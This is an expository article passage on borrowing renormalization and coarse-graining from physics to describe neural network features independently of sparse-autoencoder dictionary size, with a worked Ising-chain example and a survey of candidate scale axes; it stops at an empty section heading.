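# Renormalization and coarse-graining as models for describing neural networks independently of resolution

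## Dictionary size, feature splitting and the idea of renormalization

Renormalization is a method for working out how the description of a system has to change when one keeps less of its detail. Physicists developed it for magnets, fluids and elementary particles. Some researchers who study the inside of artificial neural networks have begun to borrow from it because they face a related difficulty. Their tools break a network's internal activity into meaningful parts, but the list of parts depends on how many the researcher allows, and no number is obviously right. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) proposed a research agenda based on this comparison, but did not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense.

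### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then rewrites in turn. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations there, and each belongs to an artificial neuron. Neurons are hard to interpret one by one because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a very small language model by the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

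Their suggested explanation is superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. This works if only a few properties are present at a time. A feature is a direction or unit, found in the activations, that a researcher takes to represent one property of the input.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a common tool for finding such directions. It is a small second network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes m numbers from it,

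f(x) = ReLU(W x + b),

where W and b are learned weights and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those numbers,

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where c is a constant vector and each dᵢ is a learned direction. The directions are the features, and together they form the dictionary. On any one input most of the f values are zero, which is why researchers call the list f a sparse code. Whatever the decoder fails to rebuild, x − x̂, is the error term. The activation therefore always equals the reconstruction plus the error term, however bad the SAE may be.

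Training pulls in two directions. In the general form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give for it, the SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f),

the squared length of the error term plus a penalty S that is larger when the code is less sparse. A larger λ buys a sparser code at the price of a worse reconstruction.

Researchers choose the dictionary size m, also called the width, before training starts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Researchers must also choose a width for transcoders, a variant of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input.

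### What happens when the dictionary grows

Base64 encodes binary data, such as a picture attached to an e-mail, as a string of letters and digits. In the 512-feature dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one feature responds to base64 text and seems to fire on every token of it. A 4,096-feature dictionary for the same layer has three base64 features. One fires mostly on letters inside base64 strings and another mostly on digits. The third responds to base64 strings that encode readable text, which was not obvious until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. Together, the three seem to cover what the single feature covered, and a 16,384-feature dictionary has many more.

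This is feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller one. The narrower features differ both in what activates them and in how they affect the network's predictions. For instance, the digit feature raises the probability that a digit comes next much less than the letter feature does, because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into a single token. The token after a digit token must therefore be something else. Another feature in the small dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of generic continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". Larger dictionaries have a machine-learning version that raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and an abstract-algebra version that does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". These are real distinctions in what the network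 computes, not noise from the tool.

When Bricken and colleagues followed three features for technical writing into larger dictionaries, they found that features could both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the features do not form a simple tree. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two distortions that occur alongside splitting. In absorption, a general feature remains but stops firing on cases covered by a more specific one. For example, a punctuation feature stops firing on commas once a separate comma feature exists. In composition, two independent properties that often occur together fuse into one feature. All three effects become more severe as the dictionary grows.

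The sparsity penalty is partly responsible for feature splitting. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) shows this with two yes-or-no properties, A and B. A dictionary with one direction for each needs two active features whenever both properties hold. A dictionary with three directions, for A alone, B alone and both together, never needs more than one. The larger dictionary carries no extra information about the input, but it always has a lower average number of active features, so training for sparsity favours it. The paper proposes minimising the total description length instead, which favours splitting only in some cases. Leask and colleagues use a similar example with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough if two of them fire for each coloured shape. With nine features, one for every combination such as "blue square", only one fires each time. For ten colours and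 ten shapes, the two dictionaries would have 20 and 100 entries.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) makes the stronger theoretical claim that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", since the method models every activation as a sparse sum of parts. If that is right, splitting is poor evidence about whether the network itself stores its concepts in a hierarchy, because the method would split them either way.

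Bricken and colleagues conjectured that feature splitting would eventually stop. They proposed an idealised set of "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that a small dictionary would cover roughly but less specifically. The exact size would then matter rather little, since a small dictionary would summarise a large one. Leask and colleagues cast some doubt on this. They compared eight SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304 on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and two more on the newer Gemma 2 2B. The larger dictionaries contained finer versions of old features, as the conjecture predicts, but also entirely new features for information that the smaller dictionaries had missed. (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites a figure of only one-third for the share of features that are new when a dictionary doubles in size.) A more serious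 problem for the conjecture was that many features in large dictionaries turned out to be compounds. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

A dictionary that grows by forming compounds has no obvious final size, and Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective. They recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two small models and one family of tools, and they leave open whether another method could find a final list of features. For now, though, SAE users can't assume that a larger dictionary will agree with a smaller one.

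Suppose we use a small dictionary and find that the base64 feature in one layer strengthens a certain feature in the next. If the base64 feature splits into three in a larger dictionary, this one link becomes three, or as many as nine if the later feature also splits into three. The network's weights and outputs have not changed, but the number of features, the number of links between them, and the share of an output credited to any one feature (its attribution) may all have changed because the researcher chose a different dictionary size. A finding that a network uses forty features for a task therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the network.

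Greenspan and colleagues liken the splitting of a coarse "scientist" feature into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer to what happens in a physical theory when quantities that coincide at low resolution become distinct at high resolution. Physics has a worked-out account of how the two descriptions are related.

### Coarse-graining and renormalization

A piece of iron contains an enormous number of atoms, each acting as a tiny magnet, but we can work out how strongly the whole piece is magnetised without tracking every one. In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed replacing each block of neighbouring atoms with a single larger magnet. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) describes how this larger magnet takes the dominant direction of the atoms in its block, while the temperature and the external field change to suitable new values. Kenneth Wilson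 built a general theory on such ideas, and *The Renormalization Group and the ε Expansion* (Wilson and Kogut, 1974) became a standard account of it.

Each round of renormalization starts with coarse-graining, which replaces many fine variables with fewer coarse ones that summarise them. This step alone only loses detail. The second step adjusts the interactions among the coarse variables and the unit of length so that the coarse description predicts the same large-scale measurements as the fine one. The adjusted interactions are called effective interactions. The cutoff is the smallest length that a description resolves. In a crystal, it starts as the distance between neighbouring atoms and grows with every round.

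In their 2013 review *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, Efrati, Wang and colleagues, including Kadanoff, write one round of renormalization as K′ = R(K). Here K is the list of all interaction strengths before the round, K′ is the list after it, and R is the rule that turns K into K′. The main results come from studying R.

### The Ising chain, worked through

The Ising model is the simplest system on which one can do the calculation by hand. Each site holds a spin, s, of either +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and a number K measures how strong this tendency is relative to the temperature. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to its weight, which is the product of one factor for each neighbouring pair, e^K if the two spins agree and e^−K if they do not. The sum of the weights of all possible arrangements is the partition function, Z, from which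 physicists derive the free energy and other thermodynamic properties.

Put the spins in a row, with no external field, and remove every second one. The procedure has the name decimation, and MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a set of lecture notes, carries it out exactly. Consider three neighbours: a, then s, then b. To remove s is not simply to delete it. One adds up the weights for both values that s could take, so that whatever influence it carried from a to b stays in the sum:

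e^(K(a+b)) + e^(−K(a+b)).

If a and b agree, this comes to 2 cosh 2K, where cosh y is the average of e^y and e^−y. If they disagree, it comes to 2. Now look for a direct coupling K′ between a and b, together with a constant factor A, that produces the same two numbers. The conditions are A e^K′ = 2 cosh 2K and A e^−K′ = 2. Dividing one by the other gives e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which one can rearrange into

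tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The calculation involves no approximation. The surviving spins form another Ising chain, with half as many members and a weaker coupling.

Start at K = 1. The hyperbolic tangent of 1 is 0.762, its square is 0.580, and the coupling that has 0.580 as its hyperbolic tangent is about 0.66. A second round gives 0.35, a third 0.11, a fourth 0.01. The coupling falls quickly, and yet the surviving spins are as closely related as they ever were. Physicists measure that relation by the correlation, the average of the product of two spins, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. For spins n sites apart in a long chain it equals (tanh K)ⁿ, a result that a problem sheet from TU Dresden asks students to prove. With the sites numbered from 0, the first two rounds look like this:

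| Stage | Sites that remain | Coupling | Correlation, sites 0 and 2 | Correlation, sites 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | all | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| After one round | every second | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| After two rounds | every fourth | 0.35 | site 2 has gone | 0.34 |

Sites 0 and 2 began as second neighbours in a chain with coupling 1 and became direct neighbours with coupling 0.66. Both descriptions give a correlation of 0.58 between them. Deleting the middle spins but leaving the coupling at 1, which is coarse-graining without renormalization, would give 0.76. One round also doubles the spacing between sites, so the distance over which correlations die away is about 3.7 of the original spacings but about 1.8 of the new ones, which is the same physical distance.

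The constant A also matters because it holds the removed spins' contribution to the free energy. Without it, the partition function of the short chain would not equal that of the long one. Dropping A would not change the correlations in the table, since it has no effect on the probabilities of the surviving spins. Even with A, some correlations can't be calculated from the short chain alone, such as the one between sites 0 and 1, because the first round removes site 1.

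### Two dimensions and the couplings that appear

The chain is an unusually kind example. Arrange the spins on a square grid instead and remove half of them in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin now had four neighbours, and summing over its two values ties all four of them together. University of Mississippi's *The 2-Dimensional Ising Model* (2014), also a set of lecture notes, gives the couplings that result:

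- between nearest neighbours on the new grid, ¼ ln cosh 4K;
- between spins on opposite sides of a removed site, ⅛ ln cosh 4K;
- among all four spins around a removed site at once, ⅛ ln cosh 4K − ½ ln cosh 2K.

The original grid had only nearest-neighbour couplings, and coarse-graining produced the other two kinds. The grid passes between a disordered and a magnetised state at the critical value K = 0.441, where the three couplings after coarse-graining are about 0.27, 0.14 and −0.04. The four-spin coupling depends on the product of all four spins, and no set of pairwise couplings can reproduce it.

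The second round starts with three kinds of coupling, and removing spins then produces further kinds with longer range. Every round adds more, so an exact calculation becomes impossible. The Mississippi notes drop the four-spin coupling and fold the diagonal one into the nearest-neighbour coupling, which gives a rule with a single coupling again, K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K. This rule places the critical coupling at 0.507, some 15 per cent too high. According to the MIT notes, some such approximation is usually necessary and most are uncontrolled, meaning that nobody has a bound on the error they introduce.

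New terms produced by coarse-graining are harmless if they are small or fit the theory's existing form. In *Introduction to Renormalization*, an online course from the Santa Fe Institute, DeDeo reserves the word "non-renormalizable" for theories where coarse-graining produces terms that one can neither neglect nor absorb. He says that theories that lose a great deal of fine detail suit the method best. On this usage, a coarse description of a network or a magnet is a concern if it needs ever more kinds of interaction to stay accurate.

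### Fixed points, relevance and universality

A fixed point is a set of interactions that coarse-graining maps to itself, so that R(K*) = K*. The Ising chain has one at K* = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at infinite K*, where they are all aligned. Any finite, nonzero coupling shrinks toward zero with each round of coarse-graining, so a long enough chain always looks disordered at large scales. The shortened rule for the square grid has a fixed point at a finite, nonzero coupling, 0.507. A coupling slightly above that value grows with each round, and one slightly below it shrinks.

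The rate at which the coupling moves away from the fixed point is more informative than the fixed point's location. Near 0.507, each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by about 1.45, while the spacing between spins grows by a factor of √2. The distance therefore grows as the 1.07th power of the length scale. This power is a scaling exponent, whose exact value for the two-dimensional Ising model is 1. The crude rule misplaced the critical coupling by 15 per cent, but its exponent is within 7 per cent of the exact value. Approximations can also land near the truth by luck. The MIT notes quote a more elaborate scheme that yields 1.053 and comment that the agreement is probably accidental.

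When a system has several kinds of interaction, certain combinations of them each change at their own rate under coarse-graining. *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems* (Nelson and Fisher, 1975) gives the standard classification. Close to a fixed point, one round of coarse-graining multiplies each combination by a factor Λ = b^λ, where b is the factor by which lengths grow and λ is the scaling exponent. A combination is relevant if Λ is greater than 1, irrelevant if Λ is less than 1, and marginal if Λ equals 1. An external magnetic field on the Ising chain is relevant near the aligned fixed point because it doubles with every round, so even a faint field eventually determines which way the spins point at large scales.

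An irrelevant interaction shrinks under repeated coarse-graining, but it may be large at the fine scale and may matter a good deal for measurements at that scale. Whether an interaction is irrelevant also depends on the fixed point. Near the disordered fixed point of the chain, the nearest-neighbour coupling shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 in one round, whereas near the fixed point at 0.507 on the grid, any excess over the fixed value grows.

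Irrelevant interactions are the source of universality, the observation that very different materials behave identically near their critical points. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* traces the explicit hypothesis to Kadanoff and Robert Griffiths, working in parallel in 1971. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) describes the mechanism as focusing. If the relevant combinations are set to zero, the irrelevant ones fade after enough rounds of renormalization, and a continuum of different starting systems, which together make up a universality class, arrives at a single fixed point.

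Efrati and colleagues give the classic example of two systems in the same universality class, a magnet and a fluid at the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. The underlying symmetry exchanges up and down spins in the magnet, and dense and thin regions in the fluid. The Ising model describes both. A system's dimension and symmetry largely determine its class, and the atomic details don't affect it. A physicist can therefore learn something exact about a real fluid from a toy model of arrows on a grid, and people who study neural networks would like this kind of result more than any other part of the theory.

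### Three meanings of "invariant"

The claim that a quantity "does not depend on scale" can mean any of three things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest concerns a conserved quantity, a number that a coarse-graining step leaves unchanged. The partition function is one, and so is the correlation of 0.58 between two surviving spins. Conservation holds at every coupling, including K = 1 and K = 0.3, whether or not the system is near a critical point, because physicists choose the new couplings to make it hold. Nelson and Fisher explicitly require the procedure to keep the partition function the same. Checking that a quantity is conserved therefore tests whether the coarse-graining was done correctly, but gives little information about what kind of system one has. The counterpart in a network would be some total that stays the same whether one base64 feature carries it or three do.

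A fixed point is a much stronger condition than a conserved partition function, because the interactions must also stay the same under coarse-graining. The chain at K = 1 conserves its partition function exactly but is far from a fixed point, since its coupling falls from 1 to 0.66 to 0.35. A system is strictly scale-invariant only at a fixed point. To show this for a network, one would need a rule for merging features and a table of interaction strengths among them, and would have to find that merging leaves the table unchanged.

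Even in physics, whether a fixed point appears also depends on the coarse-graining rule. *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce* points out that decimation, repeated indefinitely, has no critical fixed points. The reason follows from the table for the chain. Decimation preserves the correlation between any two surviving spins, while the distance between them, in units of the new spacing, gets smaller. At a fixed point the couplings stay the same, so the correlation at the longer distance would have to equal the correlation at the shorter one, and correlations could not weaken with distance. But they do weaken on the square grid at its critical point. The fixed point at 0.507 exists only because the notes dropped some couplings and merged others. Other rules avoid the problem by rescaling the size of the spins as well as the distances. If a researcher merges features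 repeatedly and finds no fixed point, the reason may be the merging rule rather than the network.

The remaining meaning concerns scaling exponents. Here the quantity changes with resolution, often by a lot, but the power with which it changes stays the same. Otherwise unrelated systems can share that power, as the magnet and the fluid do. It can also survive a change of method. Nelson and Fisher constructed an infinite family of coarse-graining rules for the same Ising chain. The rules gave different results for the high-temperature fixed point and for the exact combinations of temperature and field in which to express results away from the critical point, but they all gave the same critical exponents. That makes exponents attractive to anyone who has to choose among several kinds of SAE without firm grounds. But if some count grows as a steady power of dictionary size in one network, with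 one training recipe, the fitted power describes only that case. To treat it as an exponent in the physicists' sense, one would want to see the same power in a dictionary built another way, and preferably in another network.

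## Choosing what counts as scale in a network

In the Ising chain, the spacing of the spins defines scale. The spins sit at fixed distances from one another, each interacts with its neighbours, and a round of coarse-graining doubles the spacing. The neurons in a layer and the features in a dictionary have no positions, so there is no physical sense in which two of them are close together. To coarse-grain a network, researchers must first choose an axis along which some descriptions count as coarser than others.

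### Implicit and explicit renormalization

Much of the work on this choice comes from Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety research organisation formerly called PIBBSS. In March 2025 it published a roadmap that Lauren Greenspan wrote and developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira. In February 2026 Greenspan and eleven co-authors published a more cautious and more specific agenda under the name scale-aware interpretability.

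Both documents distinguish two kinds of renormalization. Implicit renormalization is coarse-graining that the network carries out during training or while it processes an input. A theory of it would describe which details of the data the network keeps and which it discards. Explicit renormalization is coarse-graining that a researcher carries out afterwards, with a tool, to get a description that people can read. The roadmap treats SAEs as an early attempt at the explicit kind. Ideally, the researcher's coarse description would lie on the path the network followed in building its own. If it doesn't, the tool has either added human concepts the network does not use or lost some of the network's structure.

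The agenda also distinguishes implicit from explicit cutoffs. A network's implicit cutoff is the limit on what it can resolve with finite capacity and finite data. Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that this cutoff reflects a hierarchy of features, and they point to indirect signs of such a hierarchy, such as directions in which activations hardly vary. An explicit cutoff is a setting of the researcher's tool, such as the dictionary size or the number of clusters. On their account, a good explicit cutoff may be coarser than the implicit one but should not be finer, because a finer tool would describe distinctions that the network never learned.

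This partly clarifies when a dictionary is too large. The separate base64 features for letters and digits affect the network's next-token predictions differently, so the split reflects a difference in the network's computation. If two features split from one parent had the same effect on everything downstream, that would be a reason to suspect that the dictionary had gone past the implicit cutoff. Nobody has yet turned this into a general procedure for choosing a dictionary's size.

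Whatever the axis, the agenda specifies what a coarse-graining scheme should take in:

- a set of features, which may be directions in activation space but may also come from weights, gradients or the data;
- an axis of scale, with a cutoff on it;
- one or more observables, meaning measurable quantities that coarse-graining should preserve, each with a permitted error.

For the base64 example, one might start with a 16,384-feature dictionary and require the predicted probability of a digit to stay within one percentage point of its original value. The scheme should return a smaller set of features, rank them by their contribution to the observables, and bound how much the discarded features could change those observables (the property called separation of scales).

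The ranking depends on the observable. A feature that hardly affects the probability of a digit may greatly affect the probability of a closing quotation mark. The agenda's glossary gives both the physicist's definition of relevance, which is growth under repeated coarse-graining, and a looser one for networks, in which a feature is relevant if perturbing it significantly changes the chosen observables. An interaction that is irrelevant in the physicist's sense can still be relevant in the looser one.

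### Dictionary size

Dictionary size is the obvious candidate for the scale axis because researchers already vary it, but Greenspan and colleagues treat it as a control parameter, a setting that selects broad regimes of behaviour. They list "SAE dimension" with learning rate, network width and dataset size, and stress that individual hyperparameters of this sort are not the scale direction they have in mind. They do suggest that SAEs can probe a network at an adjustable scale, because feature splitting resembles a renormalization flow, the sequence of descriptions that repeated coarse-graining produces.

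Their reason applies to the learning rate or the network's width, which change the trained network, but only poorly to dictionary size, because the network stays the same whatever dictionary one trains on it. They qualify the comparison with feature splitting by saying that the real scale is probably more complicated than a single hyperparameter, but they don't explain how the two passages fit together.

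One way to reconcile them is to separate the axis, which determines the order in which detail disappears, from the cutoff, which determines where to stop. On the Ising chain a single number gives both, because the spins are evenly spaced and the fraction that remains determines how far apart they are. The number of features in a dictionary doesn't determine how fine any one of them is, since the same dictionary may hold a broad punctuation feature and a narrow one for commas. Leask and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries add new features alongside the finer ones. In a magnet, this would be like shrinking the lattice spacing and enlarging the sample at the same time.

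On this reading, dictionary size is an explicit but crude cutoff. Someone who wants a description that does not depend on it can vary the size freely and look for what stays the same, without assuming that each doubling is one round of renormalization.

### Number of active features

Another candidate is the number of features active on a given input. Three active features describe a sentence more coarsely than thirty do, and one can compare this number between dictionaries of different sizes.

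Matching pursuit SAEs give the counted features an order. Greenspan and colleagues describe them as selecting the dictionary feature that best explains the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the process on the remainder. Features selected early tend to be coarser, so stopping after three steps gives a coarse description, and continuing to thirty refines it without replacing the first three features. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, also learn coarse features first.

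But the active count depends partly on the researcher's choice of sparsity penalty, since a heavier penalty lowers it. A lower count does not always mean a coarser description. A single "blue square" feature is as detailed as separate features for blue and square, yet it counts as one instead of two.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses the active count differently. It derives a boundary in the active count that predicts transitions in absorption in a controlled synthetic setting, then looks for the structural consequences in real SAE dictionaries. There it reports a signal at the level of whole families of features, but leaves for later work how much of that signal comes from the parent feature and how much from the children. Changing the active count here is like changing a magnet's temperature, which can move the magnet across a phase boundary but does not coarse-grain it.

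### Eigenvalue order in a kernel

The agenda devotes more space to kernels than to any other candidate. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similarly the network treats them. For example, four inputs might form two pairs, with each input having similarity 1 with itself, 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each input in the other pair. These sixteen numbers form a matrix. Its eigenvectors are the patterns of values across the inputs that the matrix only rescales, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is its scaling factor.

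| Pattern across the four inputs | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All the same (+, +, +, +) | 2.1 |
| First pair against second pair (+, +, −, −) | 1.7 |
| Difference within the first pair (+, −, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
| Difference within the second pair (0, 0, +, −) | 0.1 |

Coarse-graining keeps the patterns with large eigenvalues and drops the rest. If we keep the top two and rebuild the matrix, each input's similarity to itself and to its partner is 0.95, so partners are indistinguishable in the coarse description. The similarity between inputs from different pairs is still exactly 0.1. The drop in eigenvalues from 1.7 to 0.1 suggests where to put the cutoff.

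The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the one that matters most here. For a network with a single output f, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f lists how much f changes with each of the network's weights. A small training step that raises the output on x will also move the output on x′, by an amount proportional to K(x, x′). If the kernel stays fixed during training, its eigenvalues set how fast the network learns each pattern. Another common choice, the kernel of the neural network Gaussian process, measures how strongly the outputs on two inputs correlate across randomly initialised networks.

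Ordering patterns by eigenvalue has two advantages over using dictionary size as the scale. The top ten patterns are always among the top twenty, so a finer description extends a coarser one instead of replacing it. The order also comes from the network and a set of inputs, without a sparsity penalty. The main weakness is that the cleanest theory applies to extremely wide networks whose kernels hardly change in training. These networks do not learn the new features that interpretability researchers want to find.

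One can still compute a trained network's kernel from its actual gradients, and this is called the empirical NTK. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether its leading eigenvectors correspond to known features. Two of the test networks, a small multilayer perceptron and a one-layer transformer, had learned addition modulo a number, which researchers already knew they did using waves of particular frequencies. The leading eigenvectors lined up with those waves. The alignment changed fastest near the start of grokking, the sudden improvement on unseen examples that can come long after a network has memorised its training set. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the leading directions matched parts of speech and other grammatical features better than the same number of directions from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the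 activations vary along them.

This is good evidence that the top of the spectrum contains interpretable features. It doesn't establish that eigenvalues order concepts from coarse to fine. The baseline for the language model was principal component analysis, not an SAE, and Greenspan and colleagues, including Lin, leave open how kernel features relate to SAE features.

*Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post that its author wrote with the AI model Claude, proposes a way to derive coarse variables from a kernel. It turns the similarities into a random walk whose walker steps more often between similar items. In the four-input example, we divide each row of the matrix by its total, 2.1. At each step, the walker then stays within its current pair with probability 0.905 and crosses to the other with probability 0.095. The eigenvalues become 1, 0.81, 0.05 and 0.05. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a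 decay time of −1/ln λ steps, so information about which pair the walker started in decays over about 4.7 steps, while information about which member of the pair it started at decays over about a third of a step.

The post then applies PCCA+, a method from the study of molecular motion, which counts the slow eigenvalues before the gap and forms that many groups. Here it would form two, one for each pair. An item between groups can belong partly to both, which is useful if two circuits share weights. The walk between the two groups still has the eigenvalue 0.81, so this coarse-graining step preserves the slow timescale, and the method can be applied again to the result.

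The proposal has not been tested experimentally, and real spectra may not have such a clear gap. If there is no gap, according to the post, the method at least reveals that no trustworthy cut exists. When weights do not form clean groups, the post suggests sorting the inputs into contexts and testing whether the weights group more cleanly within each context than across all of them. The post acknowledges that the method still lacks a fixed point or some structure that different networks share, and that without one it is coarse-graining inspired by renormalization, not renormalization itself.

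### Depth, noise level and text span

A network's layers already come in order, so researchers who use depth as the scale don't have to choose an ordering. In an image classifier, later layers combine curves into larger objects such as cats. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) reviews several papers that treat a transformer's layers as successive rounds of renormalization that move gradually from syntax towards meaning. The study's own networks leave out attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, to make the coarse-graining interpretation unambiguous, but this makes them less similar to the language models on which people train SAEs.

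The theory is firmer for networks before training. Greenspan and colleagues summarise calculations, from the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, of how a signal changes from layer to layer. Depending on how the random initial weights are set, either different inputs become indistinguishable in late layers or small differences between them grow rapidly. A critical line separates the two cases, and networks train best near it. These calculations do use renormalization ideas, but they help to choose initial weights rather than to interpret what a trained network has learned. Depth also can't order the features within a single layer, where most comparisons between dictionaries take place.

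Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab treated depth as scale in 2014, when they claimed an exact mapping between deep learning and a renormalization scheme due to Kadanoff. They used restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn a probability distribution over their inputs and are closely related to the Ising model. According to Greenspan and colleagues, later work suggested that without further assumptions, these machines do not always find the large-scale features physicists want from renormalization. The machines also proved difficult to scale up, and modern systems rarely use them. Mehta and Schwab's paper gave the analogy an early formal basis, but it does not show that a modern language model renormalizes its input.

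Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have a more natural scale. Adding noise to a picture destroys textures and edges first and the overall composition later, so the noise level orders detail from fine to coarse. Greenspan and colleagues call diffusion a prime example of implicit renormalization. They cite work on hierarchical data that predicted a critical point in the noising process beyond which the chance of recovering an image's original class drops to zero, a prediction later confirmed on real data. They caution that the parallel is incomplete, since diffusion is a trained and roughly reversible process on individual samples. Ordinary language models predict one token after another, so they have no noise level to use as a scale.

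For language, scale could be the span of text over which something stays constant. The topic or the speaker may last for pages, while a grammatical dependency may end within a few words. Real-space mutual information, a method from physics, suggests how to make this precise. It compresses a small region of a system into a summary that keeps as much information as possible about what lies beyond a surrounding buffer. A wider buffer filters out more short-range detail. In a text, one might summarise a sentence by keeping the information it carries about the text two hundred tokens later, which would favour the topic over the grammar.

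Researchers have shown that this method works on physical systems, and a version exists for irregular graphs, but the examples that Greenspan and colleagues report are not language models. Attention also makes the method harder to apply, because it connects distant tokens directly, and renormalization works best when most interactions are short-range. Ordering by text span may also give a different result from ordering by eigenvalue. If there is a single natural scale, the agenda's best guess is that it combines several scales researchers can already measure.

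### Which end is coarse?

Even when they have chosen an axis, people have disagreed about which way a network moves along it. The roadmap described training as a move from coarse to fine, in which the network starts with a simple description of its data and adds structure until it can handle new cases. The interpreter later coarse-grains the result. Ari Brill, a former astrophysicist who later co-authored the agenda, asked whether the direction should be reversed. He argued that a classifier turns a detailed image into a single label, and that it generalises because it throws away details that don't affect the label.

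The reply was that both can be right. Training adds detail to what the network can represent, whereas processing one input usually removes detail, though later layers may also be seen as refining the input. Any description of scale therefore has to specify which process it covers. The agenda reviews two theories with opposite conventions. One puts the patterns a network can learn at the coarse end and removes the unlearnable ones. The other puts a random network at the coarse end and reaches finer descriptions as data arrive, which makes learning the inverse of coarse-graining. The direction is less contentious for dictionaries. Coarse-graining should go from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, even if the smaller one isn't a perfect summary.

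A commenter who introduced themselves as a field theorist made a sharper complaint under *Renormalization Redux*, a companion post to the roadmap. Calculations in quantum field theory often give infinite answers. Physicists therefore introduce a regulator, such as a maximum momentum, to make the answers finite, and then adjust the theory's constants so that its predictions no longer depend on that maximum. The commenter objected that the post had never named its regulator, asking, "So what's the regulator for AI interpretability?" The post had discussed the network's width and the ratio of depth to width, but these might equally be measures of how good an approximation is.

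The reply cited discrete systems such as lattices, where physicists can choose a rule for merging variables. It offered the depth-to-width ratio as one cutoff and a limit set by the data as another, but how the two work together remained open. The agenda's list of explicit cutoffs now names some regulators, including dictionary size, but the commenter had also asked for a justification. A physicist can justify a maximum momentum by arguing that the theory holds only at low energies. Justifying a 16,384-feature dictionary in the same way would require measuring the network's implicit cutoff, which nobody has done.

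### From the agenda to working tools

Greenspan and colleagues propose developing a toy model and then a tool for studying scale, following the recent history of SAEs. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in tiny networks whose true features they knew. That toy model made the superposition hypothesis precise, and within about a year SAEs had become a mainstream tool for real models. The proposed Toy Model of Renormalization would be a small network trained on synthetic data with a known hierarchy, so that researchers could check whether a proposed coarse-graining recovers it. The General Renormalization Tool would then extract descriptions at several scales from real models, as SAEs now extract features at one scale.

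The agenda sketches both but leaves their development for later. It mentions some early work, including Brill's code for generating synthetic hierarchical data and a forthcoming SAE that learns hierarchies of features. *Introducing PIRAMID* describes a research division that Principles of Intelligence has since set up for this kind of work. Vaintrob leads its learning theory team, and Andrew Mack, another co-author of the agenda, leads its team on applications to interpretability. Neither the division's launch nor Lin's earlier kernel experiments provide a general tool of the kind the agenda describes.

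One attempt to renormalize neurons shows how much the method depends on the scale that networks lack. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), a study of grokking, merges 500 neurons into 250 blocks and summarises the interactions before and after the merge with two numbers each. It then fits a linear rule, plus a constant, that maps the old pair to the new one. This rule is an approximate form of the physicists' K′ = R(K) and holds around the centre of the grokking transition. The study lists three standard steps of renormalization and adapts two of them, merging and tracking the interactions. It does not adapt the other step, rescaling, which changes the unit of length.

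Rescaling is difficult because a network has no unit of length. Greenspan and colleagues note that any equivalent of one for networks must rest on principles currently unknown. Scaling exponents depend on which equivalent is chosen. Suppose that one round of merging halves the number of neurons and doubles some combination of interactions. If the neurons lay along a line, lengths would grow by a factor of 2 and the exponent would be 1. If they lay on a square grid, lengths would grow by √2 and the exponent would be 2.

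## Matching the features of small and large dictionaries

Decimating the Ising chain uses a known coarse-graining map, in which each surviving spin keeps its value. Training two SAEs of different sizes separately does not produce such a map. It does not show, for example, that three base64 features in one dictionary correspond to a single feature in the other. Researchers must either work out the correspondence afterwards or train the dictionaries together so that they share features from the start.

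### Comparing directions

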